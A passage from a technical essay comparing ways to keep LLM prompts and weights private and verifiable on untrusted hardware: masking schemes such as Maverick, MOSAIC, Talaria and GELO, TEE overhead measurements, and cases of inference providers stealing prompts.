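For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, multiplying them directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. During prefill, the trusted part can check all the prompt's tokens together. But during decode, the model multiplies each weight matrix W by a single vector x, and combining the rows of W takes as much work as computing Wx directly.

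### Hiding the input behind a mask

The trusted part can hide x by adding a random vector x′. For example, suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), x = (5, 6), and arithmetic wraps around at 101. With the mask x′ = (40, 70), the GPU receives the masked input (45, 76) instead of x and returns W(x + x′) = (96, 35). The trusted part subtracts Wx′ = (79, 97) to get Wx = (17, 39). Like a single secret share, the masked input reveals nothing about x if the mask is uniformly random and never reused.

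Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh's 2018 system, Slalom, combines masks with Freivalds' check. It runs the trusted part in Intel's SGX and sends the multiplications to an ordinary GPU. Slalom computes Wx′ and the blended rows in advance, which shortens the wait for an answer. The trusted part's total work doesn't fall, because each multiplication sent to the GPU needs a new mask, and preparing that mask takes an equally large multiplication. Slalom can reuse the blended rows, but only for a limited number of requests, because they gradually leak.

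Language models also contain products that a mask does not fit. Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to moving enough work out of the TEE. If the trusted part masks both matrices, it has to remove

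(Q + R)(K + S) − QK = QS + RK + RS,

and two of these terms depend on the prompt, so it cannot prepare them in advance. Many designs therefore leave attention to the trusted part. For the hospital's 8,000-token record and a model like Llama-3-8B, that is roughly an eighth of all the multiplications.

### Maverick: making a small sample reliable

Maverick, which Merbaum and colleagues at Yale published in September 2026, solves both of Slalom's problems with error-correcting codes.

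Maverick lets a client save work by checking only a few values from a GPU's answer. It first encodes the answer so that a single wrong number changes a large share of the encoded values. Without this encoding, if the GPU returned 4,096 numbers and falsified one, checking 31 of them would catch the false number less than 1% of the time.

The line in the sumcheck example was such an encoding. The right answer, (17, 39), gives the line 17 + 22t, and a false answer of (17, 40) gives 17 + 23t. A client that checks one of the two numbers at random misses the error half the time. If it instead checks a random one of the eight points at t = 0, 1, …, 7, it misses the error one time in eight, because the lines agree only at t = 0. The client finds the correct value at a point by blending the rows of W and multiplying the result by x.

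The blended rows depend only on the weights, so anyone can compute them once and publish them, and anyone else can check them. The client then reads only the few rows its sample requires.

In general, a wrong answer passes one round of the check with probability at most

(1 − δ)ᵏ + 1/(p − 1),

where δ is the share of encoded values that any error is certain to change and k is the number of values in the sample. The second term covers the chance that errors cancel when the client adds the sampled values with random multipliers. In one test, Merbaum and colleagues used δ = 1/2, k = 31 and a prime of about two billion, which gives a chance of about one in a billion. The client runs the check twice.

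This guarantee doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so even a GPU operator with unlimited computing power could not break it. But the client has to keep its choice of sample secret until the answer is fixed.

### A laptop that checks a 400-billion-parameter model

In Maverick's verification-only mode, the client gives up secrecy by sending a readable prompt. The server runs the whole model and streams back the result of every multiplication by the weights. The client repeats the steps in between, which take less computation, checks the multiplications, and confirms that each token is the one with the highest score. Ordinary processors round some functions differently, which would cause false alarms, so Maverick builds every step from five basic operations, such as addition and square root, that give the same result on every standard processor.

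Merbaum and colleagues tested this with Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve takes almost a minute to prove one token from the same model. A laptop without a separate GPU received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second, depending on prompt length, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU managed 24 to 33. Neither machine could have run the model. The server only runs the model and sends the results.

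The network connection is often the bottleneck. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, the server sends 13.8 megabytes per generated token, which takes 0.12 seconds at one gigabit per second. It also has to send the results for every token of the prompt. By the same arithmetic, processing the hospital's 8,000-token record on an 8-billion-parameter model would mean sending about 32 gigabytes, which would take more than four minutes at that speed. A client with a suitable GPU can avoid this transfer by processing the prompt itself.

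Storage is a problem only if the client wants a new random sample for each request. With a reused sample, the laptop stored 3.3 gigabytes for Llama 4. To draw new samples, the client has to store all the blended rows, which take up 256 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B, eight times as much as the 8-bit weights. The client can reuse a sample as long as the server is honest but may have to replace it after catching the server cheating.

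Maverick's largest limitation for the hospital is that it requires openly published weights. The client receives data computed from the weights and sees the input and output of every multiplication, so it could work out the weights. The owner of a secret model would not allow this.

### Masks that are cheap to remove

To keep the prompt secret as well, Maverick needs a new mask for every multiplication without Slalom's heavy preparation. It computes each mask as x′ = Ge, where G is a public matrix and e is a secret vector that is almost entirely zero. The client has the product P = WG from a one-time preparation, so it can find the mask's effect as

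Wx′ = WGe = Pe.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix in the tests, e had 157 non-zero entries out of 32,768, so the client combined 157 columns of P instead of all 4,096 columns of W.

Because the mask Ge isn't truly random, the prompt stays secret only if nobody can feasibly distinguish Ge from a random vector. This assumption is called learning parity with noise (LPN). It differs from learning with errors in that most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong, rather than all being slightly wrong. Standard LPN is well studied, but Maverick builds G from a particular family of codes, and the security of LPN with those codes is a conjecture. The main evidence for it is that the codes resist a class of tests that includes all known practical attacks.

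A breakthrough against LPN would expose the prompt but not help anyone forge an answer. If the client is the hospital's own computer, neither guarantee depends on the server's chip.

Masks built from too few vectors can leak information about the input. Slalom at the Carnival, a follow-up to Slalom, built its masks by adding up vectors from a small public set. Suppose the set contains only the vector (1, 1), so that every mask adds the same number to both entries. The input (5, 6) might become (45, 46), which still reveals that the second entry is larger by 1. Merbaum and colleagues show that the same attack works whenever the public set has fewer vectors than the input has entries, because the server can find combinations of entries that the mask leaves unchanged. Maverick's G has eight times as many columns as the input has entries, so this attack does not apply.

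### Many round trips, and a comparison with MOSAIC

In the privacy mode, the server has to wait after each result while the client unmasks it, computes the next step and masks the new input. Generating one token with Qwen3-32B takes 257 round trips. If each took 10 milliseconds, the network delay alone would be 2.6 seconds per token, or five and a half minutes for a 128-token summary.

The privacy mode is therefore practical only where the trusted and untrusted parts are close together, such as in the same data centre. The trusted part could be a GPU in confidential mode that sends most of its work to ordinary GPUs. The provider would then need fewer confidential GPUs, but the hospital would depend on the TEE again, and the prompt would leak if either the TEE or the LPN assumption failed.

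MOSAIC, a 2026 system by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, is designed for the same arrangement. Merbaum and colleagues ran both systems on H200 GPUs with Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, at context lengths of about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens.

| | Maverick | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 trusted, 1 untrusted | 1 trusted, 3 untrusted |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 645–1,010 | 211–261 |
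| Tokens generated per second | 18.4–21.6 | 1.83–1.84 |
| Trusted GPU's time per generated token | 19–27 ms | 43 ms |
| Detects wrong results | Yes | No |
| Hides weights from untrusted GPUs | No | Yes |
| Adds noise to the output | No | Yes |

At Maverick's speeds, the 72-billion-parameter model would read the hospital's record in about 12 seconds and write a 128-token summary in another 7. No purely cryptographic system for private prompts is nearly that fast. However, Maverick's times exclude the time spent preparing masks, while MOSAIC's include it. Every token needs a new mask for each multiplication, so on a model with 257 multiplications per token, the record alone would use about two million masks. A trusted GPU can prepare them while it is idle, but a popular service would leave it little or no idle time, so the service would probably run slower than the times in the table.

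MOSAIC is slower, but it helps keep a model secret because its untrusted GPUs receive only masked weights. These take up about 290 gigabytes, so MOSAIC needs three GPUs. Earlier systems hid the weights in other ways. ShadowNet, as Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) summarise it, gives the GPU transformed weights and a masked input. The TEE then subtracts the mask's effect and reverses the transformation.

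Without a check on the results, MOSAIC does not protect the hospital from untrusted GPUs that return wrong numbers. Merbaum and colleagues prove that their check can be added to any private scheme of this kind. They also describe an extension of Maverick that hides the weights too. In this extension, whoever holds the weights has to do the preparation in private, because publishing it would no longer be safe.

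Another way to avoid Maverick's storage problem is to involve a second organisation. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that needs much less storage on the client. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it relies on two servers that do not collude, so the hospital would again have to judge whether two companies are independent of each other.

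### Talaria: a proof for masks it does not use

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a design for secret models. The hospital would control a confidential virtual machine in the provider's cloud. This machine holds the prompt and the key-value cache, computes attention and softmax, and chooses the tokens. The provider's ordinary GPUs hold the weights and multiply masked inputs by them. The virtual machine therefore never contains the model, and the hospital no longer depends on the GPU's security.

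During setup, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public matrix M_pub with m rows and d columns, where d is the length of the vectors it wants to hide. The GPU returns the product M_pub W. For each token, the virtual machine combines the rows of M_pub using secret random numbers to make a mask, and combines the rows of M_pub W using the same numbers to remove the mask's effect.

Talaria's proof that the masks hide the data assumes that every entry of a mask is independent and random, but the actual masks are combinations of m public rows, where m is smaller than d. Merbaum and colleagues found this weakness in Slalom at the Carnival. They do not discuss Talaria, but the algebra is the same. The cloud can find d − m combinations of entries that the mask doesn't change, and read them for every token. Since the provider knows the model, it could in principle compute the same combinations for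 every token in the vocabulary and look for a match.

Making m as large as d would fix this, but the virtual machine could then solve M_pub W for the weights. With Talaria's masks, more secrecy for the hospital therefore means less for the owner. The weights are at some risk whatever the size of m, because the virtual machine has access to both the input and the output of each multiplication and could work out W after enough tokens. In practice, the owner has to rely on the restrictions Talaria places on the software inside the virtual machine.

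In tests, Talaria cut the share of tokens that existing attacks could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average. These results are little evidence of how well it would resist an attack designed for its masks. Huang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious cloud and exclude physical and side-channel attacks, so an interposer on the virtual machine's memory would expose everything.

### GELO: mixing tokens together

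Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, don't claim a cryptographic proof. In GELO, a few confidential GPUs do most of the work but send some of the large multiplications in the attention layers to cheaper GPUs. The trusted part holds a matrix H with one row for each token in a batch. It multiplies H by a secret random matrix A, which mixes the rows, and undoes the mixing when the result comes back:

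A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW.

The argument for secrecy is that many pairs of A and H give the same product AH, so the product alone does not determine H. Using a new A for each batch prevents an attacker from combining observations. However, H comes from a known model that has processed ordinary text, and an attacker could use this knowledge to rule out most of the candidates for H.

A convenient choice of A already leaks something. If A is orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is also its inverse, then

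(AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH,

so the GPU learns how the columns of H relate to one another. GELO either uses a different kind of matrix, which is slower to invert, or adds random "shield" rows to the batch. Making about 5% of the rows shields was enough to stop the statistical attacks in the tests. A neural network with 60 million parameters also failed to undo the mixing.

Research on similar schemes suggests that GELO may be vulnerable. Ritual's *Cascade* reports an attack on three protocols that hid a model's intermediate values by rearranging them. The attack works because different prompts almost never produce the same values, so an attacker can test guesses against what the server sees. GELO mixes rows instead of rearranging them, but in a batch with fewer tokens than the model's width, every original row is still a combination of the mixed ones. Someone who guessed the beginning of a prompt could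 compute the matching row and test whether it is such a combination. Rounding errors might make this test less reliable, and the argument doesn't show that an actual attack would succeed.

On Llama-2 7B, GELO's mixing added about 20–30% to the computing time of the multiplications it protects. In a prototype that sent data between separate machines, the transfers took far longer than the mixing. GELO does not check the cheaper GPUs' results.

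*SpliTEE* (2026) offers a guarantee between a proof of secrecy and a heuristic. Its TEE hides inputs with noise that satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much the GPU can learn. In its simplest form, the limit is

Pr[z | x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z | x′],

where z is what the GPU sees and x and x′ are two possible inputs. If ε is close to zero, the GPU can hardly tell them apart, but at ε = 5 one input could make an observation almost 150 times as likely as the other. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on ε.

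### Splitting a secret across vendors

Splitting a prompt into secret shares between chips from two vendors protects it from a back door in one of the chips, because a single share reveals nothing about the prompt. If both chips held the readable prompt, either could leak it.

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes Otak, a system built on this idea. Two cloud providers hold shares of the input and the model and use function secret sharing to jointly compute the answer. Function secret sharing normally requires a dealer to prepare the keys, and Otak gives that job to TEEs. Each cloud has TEEs from three vendors, and these TEEs generate the keys through a separate, small MPC protocol. A single corrupt vendor learns nothing useful, even if its chips are in both clouds.

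If each vendor's chips fail with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 0.7%.

Using multiple vendors provides a layered defence, but the design as a whole still fails if either the two clouds collude or the cryptography is broken.

Otak also limits the hardware's role. Its TEEs never handle the prompt and run fewer than 1,300 lines of code, which is much easier to check than an entire operating system. Otak's running costs were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-server systems. But Nawaz and colleagues tested small networks for images and speech and assumed honest-but-curious adversaries. A language model needs far more keys, and generating them jointly on three chips would add to the work.

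*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design that, unlike Otak, tolerates a malicious host and GPU, but relies more on its protected hardware module for integrity. The evidence so far includes a security proof for an abstract protocol and tests of a software model. A real deployment would have to build and protect the module.

Vendors' failures are also less independent than the calculation assumes. TEE.fail and DDRop each worked on both Intel and AMD chips because both companies had weakened their memory encryption in similar ways. A cloud operator with interposers could attack two vendors' chips in its own building and probably recover Otak's keys, without help from either vendor or the other cloud. Placing each vendor's chips with a different company, in a different building, would make this attack much harder, but messages between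 the chips would take longer.

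## Why practitioners accept hardware guarantees for large models

Companies that sell private access to large models mostly run the whole model inside a TEE and leave out the masks, shares and proofs of the combined designs. Their argument for relying on hardware has six premises:

1. A service has to run at close to ordinary speed and cost.
2. TEEs make this possible.
3. General cryptographic methods do not yet.
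4. A TEE protects prompts, weights and integrity together, and it runs existing software.
5. The likely threats are insiders, hackers and legal demands for data, not someone at the circuit board.
6. The real alternative is no protection during processing, not cryptography.

If all six are true, the hospital should accept the chip maker's guarantee.

### How slow is too slow

Asad and Grunseid write that if protection halves throughput, most operators will give up the protection. The messaging service Signal faced this choice when it wanted to show users which of their contacts also use Signal, without learning who those contacts are. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, Signal examined several cryptographic methods, found them too slow and expensive for its number of users, and chose TEEs.

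A slowdown that readers don't notice can still raise the provider's costs. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, uses 200 milliseconds per word as its standard for speed because people read at about that rate. Many models write several times faster, so a reader might not notice if one ran at half speed, but the provider would need twice as many GPUs to serve the same customers.

The premise is therefore strongest for chat services that compete on price. A hospital that prepares summaries overnight can wait hours, and it might pay much more than usual to process a few especially sensitive records.

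### What confidential mode costs on real hardware

The ETH Zurich team first ran Llama 2 models on Intel server processors without a GPU. With 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output, the overhead was 4.8–6.2% for SGX and 5.5–10.7% for TDX. An ordinary virtual machine had an overhead of 1.8–5.4%, so security features caused only part of TDX's overhead. When a model ran across two processors, as the 70-billion-parameter version must, the overhead rose to 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. SGX's overhead rose mainly because it could not place data in the memory nearest to the processor that needed it.

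Four teams have measured the effect on GPUs. The ETH Zurich team rented an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré also used an H100, for TEEChat, a prototype chat service from Stanford described in *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200s. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the B300, a later Blackwell GPU.

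| Study | GPUs | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion parameters | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32 billion parameters, average over batch sizes | 0.3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72 billion parameters, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
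| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229 billion parameters, patched software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion parameters, patched software | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 26 to 35 billion parameters, default settings | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 120 billion parameters, limited request rate | 1.1% |

TEEChat shows a similar range of slowdowns. A simple version took 1.87 times as long as an unprotected one, while the tuned version added about 1% to the response time for models above 30 billion parameters.

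The GPU's arithmetic is not what slows down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, because every command and every piece of data now has to cross an encrypted channel. Suppose the processor sends n commands for each decode step, each command takes an extra time δ, and the step normally takes time t. The step then becomes slower by a factor of

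1 + nδ/t.

Asad and Grunseid measured a δ of about 12 microseconds on a B200. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step and a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the formula gives a slowdown factor of 1.49, and the measured factor was 1.50. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands in advance and sending them as a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown factor from 2.41 to 1.04.

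The formula also explains why small models slow down the most, since their steps are short. At batch sizes typical of online chat, Biderman and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 28.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.6% for one with 8 billion, the size of the hospital's model. Faster GPUs shorten t as well, so the relative loss grows. Yin and Wang's software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The formula leaves out some effects. It predicts that larger batches reduce the loss, as the ETH Zurich team found, but Biderman and colleagues saw the loss increase at batch sizes of 32 and above.

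A second delay occurs after each token. Inference software normally copies the finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode the software has to wait for the copy, which is why Asad and Grunseid's standard software lost 34–39%. Their patched software moves the wait to a separate thread. They measured the loss of under 1% on a model nine times as large, where any fixed delay matters less, but they also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the normal speed. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss by changing one setting, which left their B300 about 9% slower than without protection. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

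Running a model on several GPUs also requires encrypting the traffic between them. The overhead is greatest during prefill, so it affects long prompts with short answers most. On eight B200s, performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048. In another test, on four GPUs with 8,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, it fell by 12.6%. The hospital's requests also have long prompts and short answers, but its model fits on one GPU, so there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

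A service that often switches between models loses much more, because it has to send all the weights through the encrypted channel each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that H100s without confidential mode had 45–70% higher throughput in this situation. With better software, Yin and Wang reduced the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

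Providers also need spare capacity. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than without it.

The slowdown hardly matters for the hospital. At the speeds assumed in earlier sections, an unprotected GPU would read the 8,000-token record in 0.3 seconds and write a 128-token summary in another second, so a 10% overhead would add about 0.13 seconds. Attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each TEEChat conversation, which is longer than the entire summary would take. However, the hospital's software could run this check once in the morning and repeat it only when the connection or the machine changes.

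Most of these measurements come from people with an interest in the result. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells inference in TEEs, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Intel gave the ETH Zurich study money and hardware. NVIDIA's advertised figure of up to 98% of normal performance is a best case. Tinfoil (2026), another seller of TEE inference, points out that NVIDIA promised "nearly identical throughput" in its technical brief on Blackwell without publishing the measurements behind it. Still, Phala's staff had no commercial reason to exaggerate a loss of 13–28%, and the teams agree on where the delays come from. The evidence supports the second premise for software tuned for confidential mode, but not for standard software on a fast GPU.

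### How far behind the cryptographic methods are

The table compares a TEE with the cryptographic methods and Maverick, which lets a client check or mask work it sends to an untrusted GPU.

| Method | Goals it serves | Main assumptions | Cost on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Secret prompt, secret weights, right model | Honest vendor with safe keys, sound chip, untouched board, right code that the client checks | Usually under 10% with tuned software |
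| Homomorphic encryption | Secret prompt | Ring-LWE is hard, and the client keeps its key and decrypted results from the server | 12,000 to 70,000 times as slow |
| MPC, two servers and a dealer | Secret prompt, and secret weights in some arrangements | No two of the three pool what they know, and all follow the protocol | About 73 times as slow, with 160 GB of keys for 64 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Right model, without revealing its weights | Hard mathematical problems or a sound hash function, and correct software | About 72 times the GPU time, mostly after the answer |
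| Maverick, verification only | Right model, if its weights are public | The client keeps its random sample secret until the server has answered | Little extra work for the server; a laptop checks 7–15 tokens per second |
| Maverick, privacy mode with a trusted GPU | Secret prompt, correct results from the untrusted GPU | The TEE holds and learning parity with noise is hard | 18–22 tokens per second on a 72-billion-parameter model, without mask preparation |

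These factors lead to very different costs for a hospital. Suppose it needs 23,000 summaries in three months, the number of sessions that Stanford's ChatEHR had after its launch, and a GPU costs $3 an hour. Without protection, the GPU time costs about $26, and a TEE with 10% overhead raises this to $28. Under MPC, reading the records for each summary would take at least 12 minutes on two GPUs, or about $28,000 in total, not including the time to write the summaries. Homomorphic encryption would take almost ten hours per summary, or about $680,000.

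A large hospital could pay $28,000 if it had to. The bigger obstacles to MPC are the delay, the 13 terabytes of keys for each record, and the need for a second, independent organisation. The computing cost of homomorphic encryption is prohibitive on its own.

When a model's weights are public, Maverick disproves the third premise for one of the three goals: confirming that the right model ran. When the weights are secret, zero-knowledge proofs are practical if the customer requests them for only a small random sample of answers.

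Maverick's privacy mode reaches the speeds in the table only with a trusted GPU alongside the untrusted one. The hospital would therefore still need a TEE to keep its prompts secret at those speeds.

The usual justifications for dismissing cryptography are partly out of date. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set homomorphic encryption aside in a footnote, saying it had "not yet matured enough to be usable in the scale and performance required". The footnote gives no figures. The ETH Zurich team cited overheads of up to 10,000 times and image classifiers that took minutes per picture. Cerium takes 43 seconds to run a language model on a short prompt, which is much faster than those examples suggest, but still too slow for a doctor who has a long record to process while a patient waits.

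Popa's argument in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* draws mainly on databases and model training. For simple tasks such as sums and counts, Popa considers both approaches fast enough and would choose between them on security and ease of deployment. Complex tasks can be much slower under cryptography. Developers of Jana, a database that uses MPC, reported that some queries ran up to 10,000 times slower than without protection. Popa also warns that some companies claiming to run complex queries or train models quickly under MPC turned out to decrypt part of the data or process part of the query in readable form. A hospital considering such a product should ask which steps the servers perform on readable data.

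The word "yet" in the third premise means that it could change, and Andreoletti and colleagues see TEEs as a stage on the way to fully homomorphic encryption. Two of the survey's five authors work at Prem AI, a private company. Cerium was about ten times as fast as the earlier system THOR on the same type of GPU, but homomorphic encryption would still need roughly four more tenfold speedups to match an unprotected model.

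### One mechanism, existing software

In the table, only the TEE serves all three goals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the customer's data and protecting the model as separate features, and a provider can offer either or both. They add that a customer who cannot check what the program in the TEE does with their data still has to trust the model's owner. Publishing the code that runs the model would solve this without revealing the weights. The AI company Cohere plans to publish this code for its confidential service, Model Vault, so that auditors can check that it does not record or export prompts (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

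Confidential computing may not protect very valuable weights well enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends it for models whose theft would be especially dangerous and which state-sponsored groups or leading intelligence services might try to steal. But RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, and current chips do not, so they do not meet its requirements for these models.

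TEEs can run existing software, which is a large advantage. A team that wants to use MPC or homomorphic encryption has to redesign the computation around operations that are efficient under encryption, which takes time and cryptographers. A confidential virtual machine avoids this work. The ETH Zurich team ran a whole document-search system inside TDX, including the database and the models that rank the results, and it was only 6–7% slower. A hospital service that searches a patient's files before writing a summary needs the same combination of database and models.

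Providers can also keep their safety filters. If a server could see only ciphertexts, a misuse filter would have to run under encryption too. Inside a TEE, the filter can read the text and report only its verdict. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and related methods can therefore improve both safety and privacy. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which an automated review sends full alerts to the customer and shows OpenAI only their category and severity.

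Moving existing software into a confidential virtual machine is not enough to make it secure. Popa notes that the user also has to set up attestation, distribute keys and define who may see which results. Popa's article recommends a product for this from Opaque, a company that grew out of research at Berkeley, where Popa works. Biderman and colleagues found no ready-made software for connecting a user's computer securely to a confidential GPU, so they wrote their own. Their demonstration also runs closed-source code from Azure inside the virtual machine, so its users still have to trust Azure.

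The largest models raise a further problem because they need several GPUs. On a B300 server, the cloud operator runs the program that connects the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can attest the GPUs but not this program or the routing tables it sets up. A customer with a single GPU does not depend on either.

### Who is likely to attack

Lawsuits give providers a practical reason to make prompts unreadable to themselves, because a company cannot hand over text that it never had in readable form. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

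A TEE alone does not prevent a court from obtaining chats, because the attested program may store them under a key that the provider holds. A court could also order the provider to start keeping copies. The provider would then have to change the program, which would change its measurement. A customer would notice if it accepts only known measurements, but not if it accepts every new version automatically.

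Customers also worry about what a provider might choose to do with their data. Kerner reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after a change in its data retention policy. In the same month, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private work had helped its model solve part of a famous problem. Neither case involved tampering with a server. The breaches at two TEE providers in November 2026 also began with software, which fits the premise.

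Some supporters of TEEs describe threats that the hardware can't handle. Biderman and colleagues distrust data centre operators, including foreign companies that control the physical machines, but trust chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD. Those chip makers don't promise protection against an operator who attaches an interposer, so anyone worried about a foreign operator with physical control has to reject the fifth premise.

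Cohere overstates its protections in the same way. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs the company's inference service, told Kerner that "No one, including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator" can see customer data. That is a fair claim about remote administrators if the software has no flaws, but not about someone with physical access.

The fifth premise is less believable the more an attacker would gain. It is reasonable for the hospital's prompts in a large cloud, since stealing a doctor's password is an easier way to get one patient's summary than bribing a technician, but it is weak for the most valuable models.

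### Compared with what?

Most prompts have no protection during processing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, handles about 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that providers who use TEEs process at most 0.5% of them. OpenRouter's customers may care less about privacy than hospitals do, but the figure gives an idea of what people choose when protection is optional.

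Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services that rely on hardware guarantees, according to the LessWrong post, and Meta uses its own for WhatsApp. Apple both designs the chips for its servers and operates the servers, as Amazon does with Nitro.

Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault in September 2026 at no extra charge. The service uses Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs and supplies an attestation report with every answer. Kerner could not determine whether the system checks the hardware for each request or only when the machine starts. The free upgrade suggests that Cohere considers the overhead small enough to absorb, although it may also be accepting a loss to win customers.

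OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the product as an alpha version without a published price. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is still building the confidential computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date. A provider may therefore be unable to protect all its customers at once, even if the overhead per request is small.

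The sixth premise leaves out some alternatives. 凤凰网 compares OpenAI's test with a free Anthropic programme that stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends misuse warnings directly to them. The programme reduces what Anthropic's staff can see afterwards but does not hide the prompt while the model processes it. A hospital with a suitable GPU can also run a small open model itself, but this does not help if it needs a much larger model or a secret one.

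A hospital can also choose not to send a record. Faisal notes that hospitals, banks and law firms have often refused to send their most sensitive data to outside AI providers. Altman hopes to change this, and wrote that "Stronger privacy protections will make frontier AI useful for a lot more work". A hospital that sends such records only because a TEE protects them takes on a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

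Suppose that a record leaks with probability q from an unprotected cloud and with a smaller probability r from a TEE. A hospital that already sends N records and starts to send M more because of the TEE lowers its expected number of leaks only if

N(q − r) > Mr.

If, purely for illustration, each record has a q = 2% chance of leaking from an ordinary server and an r = 0.5% chance of leaking from a TEE, a hospital that already sends 1,000 records cuts its expected leaks from 20 to 5 by switching to a TEE. If it then sends 3,000 more, the expected total rises back to 20. The extra summaries may still be worth the risk, but the hospital has to weigh their value against the chance of a leak, and showing that a TEE is safer than an ordinary server is no longer enough.

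## Where critics say the trade fails

A customer who relies on a TEE gets almost normal speed in exchange for accepting the chip makers' conditions. Critics think these conditions fail where customers need protection most, starting with when the operator is the attacker.

### An operator who owns the machine

*SoK* (2025), a review of whom customers have to trust, says that confidential computing in a public cloud aims to keep a customer's work private from the cloud's administrators. The operator is therefore the expected adversary. But it owns the machine and can open the case, and the chip makers exclude attacks that start with physical access from their threat models. Their marketing makes this exclusion harder to defend. Wombatech reports that all three chip makers promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a top threat.

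Some operators steal prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos planted unique web links and login credentials in about two million prompts to AI services. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes sellers on an AI marketplace who offered the lowest prices and used request logging to collect whatever customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

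A TEE would have made this kind of theft much harder. A client that checked the attestation would have refused to send anything, because software that logs prompts has a different measurement from software that doesn't. The seller would then have needed an interposer or a stolen attestation key. TEE.fail and DDRop made these affordable, but they still take far more work than changing a setting, so many petty thieves would presumably give up.

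A more determined operator would weigh the gain from stealing against the chance of exposure times the resulting loss. The Dragos study suggests that the chance of exposure is low. Intruders had access to three hosting companies for months, the earliest from mid-July, and none of the companies noticed until the researchers told them. Planted credentials catch only thieves who use them, so someone who merely read a patient's record would set off no alarm.

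How much a host stands to lose (L) varies more than its size suggests. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that three hosts had been removed but did not name them. According to Miller, one was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November. A small but publicly known company can therefore lose most of its business, while a person who resells a model from home has almost nothing to lose.

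The objection is weakest for a large cloud, but even there the evidence can depend on the operator. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) asks who holds the secret behind the virtual TPM's key in Microsoft's Azure cloud and who certifies that key.

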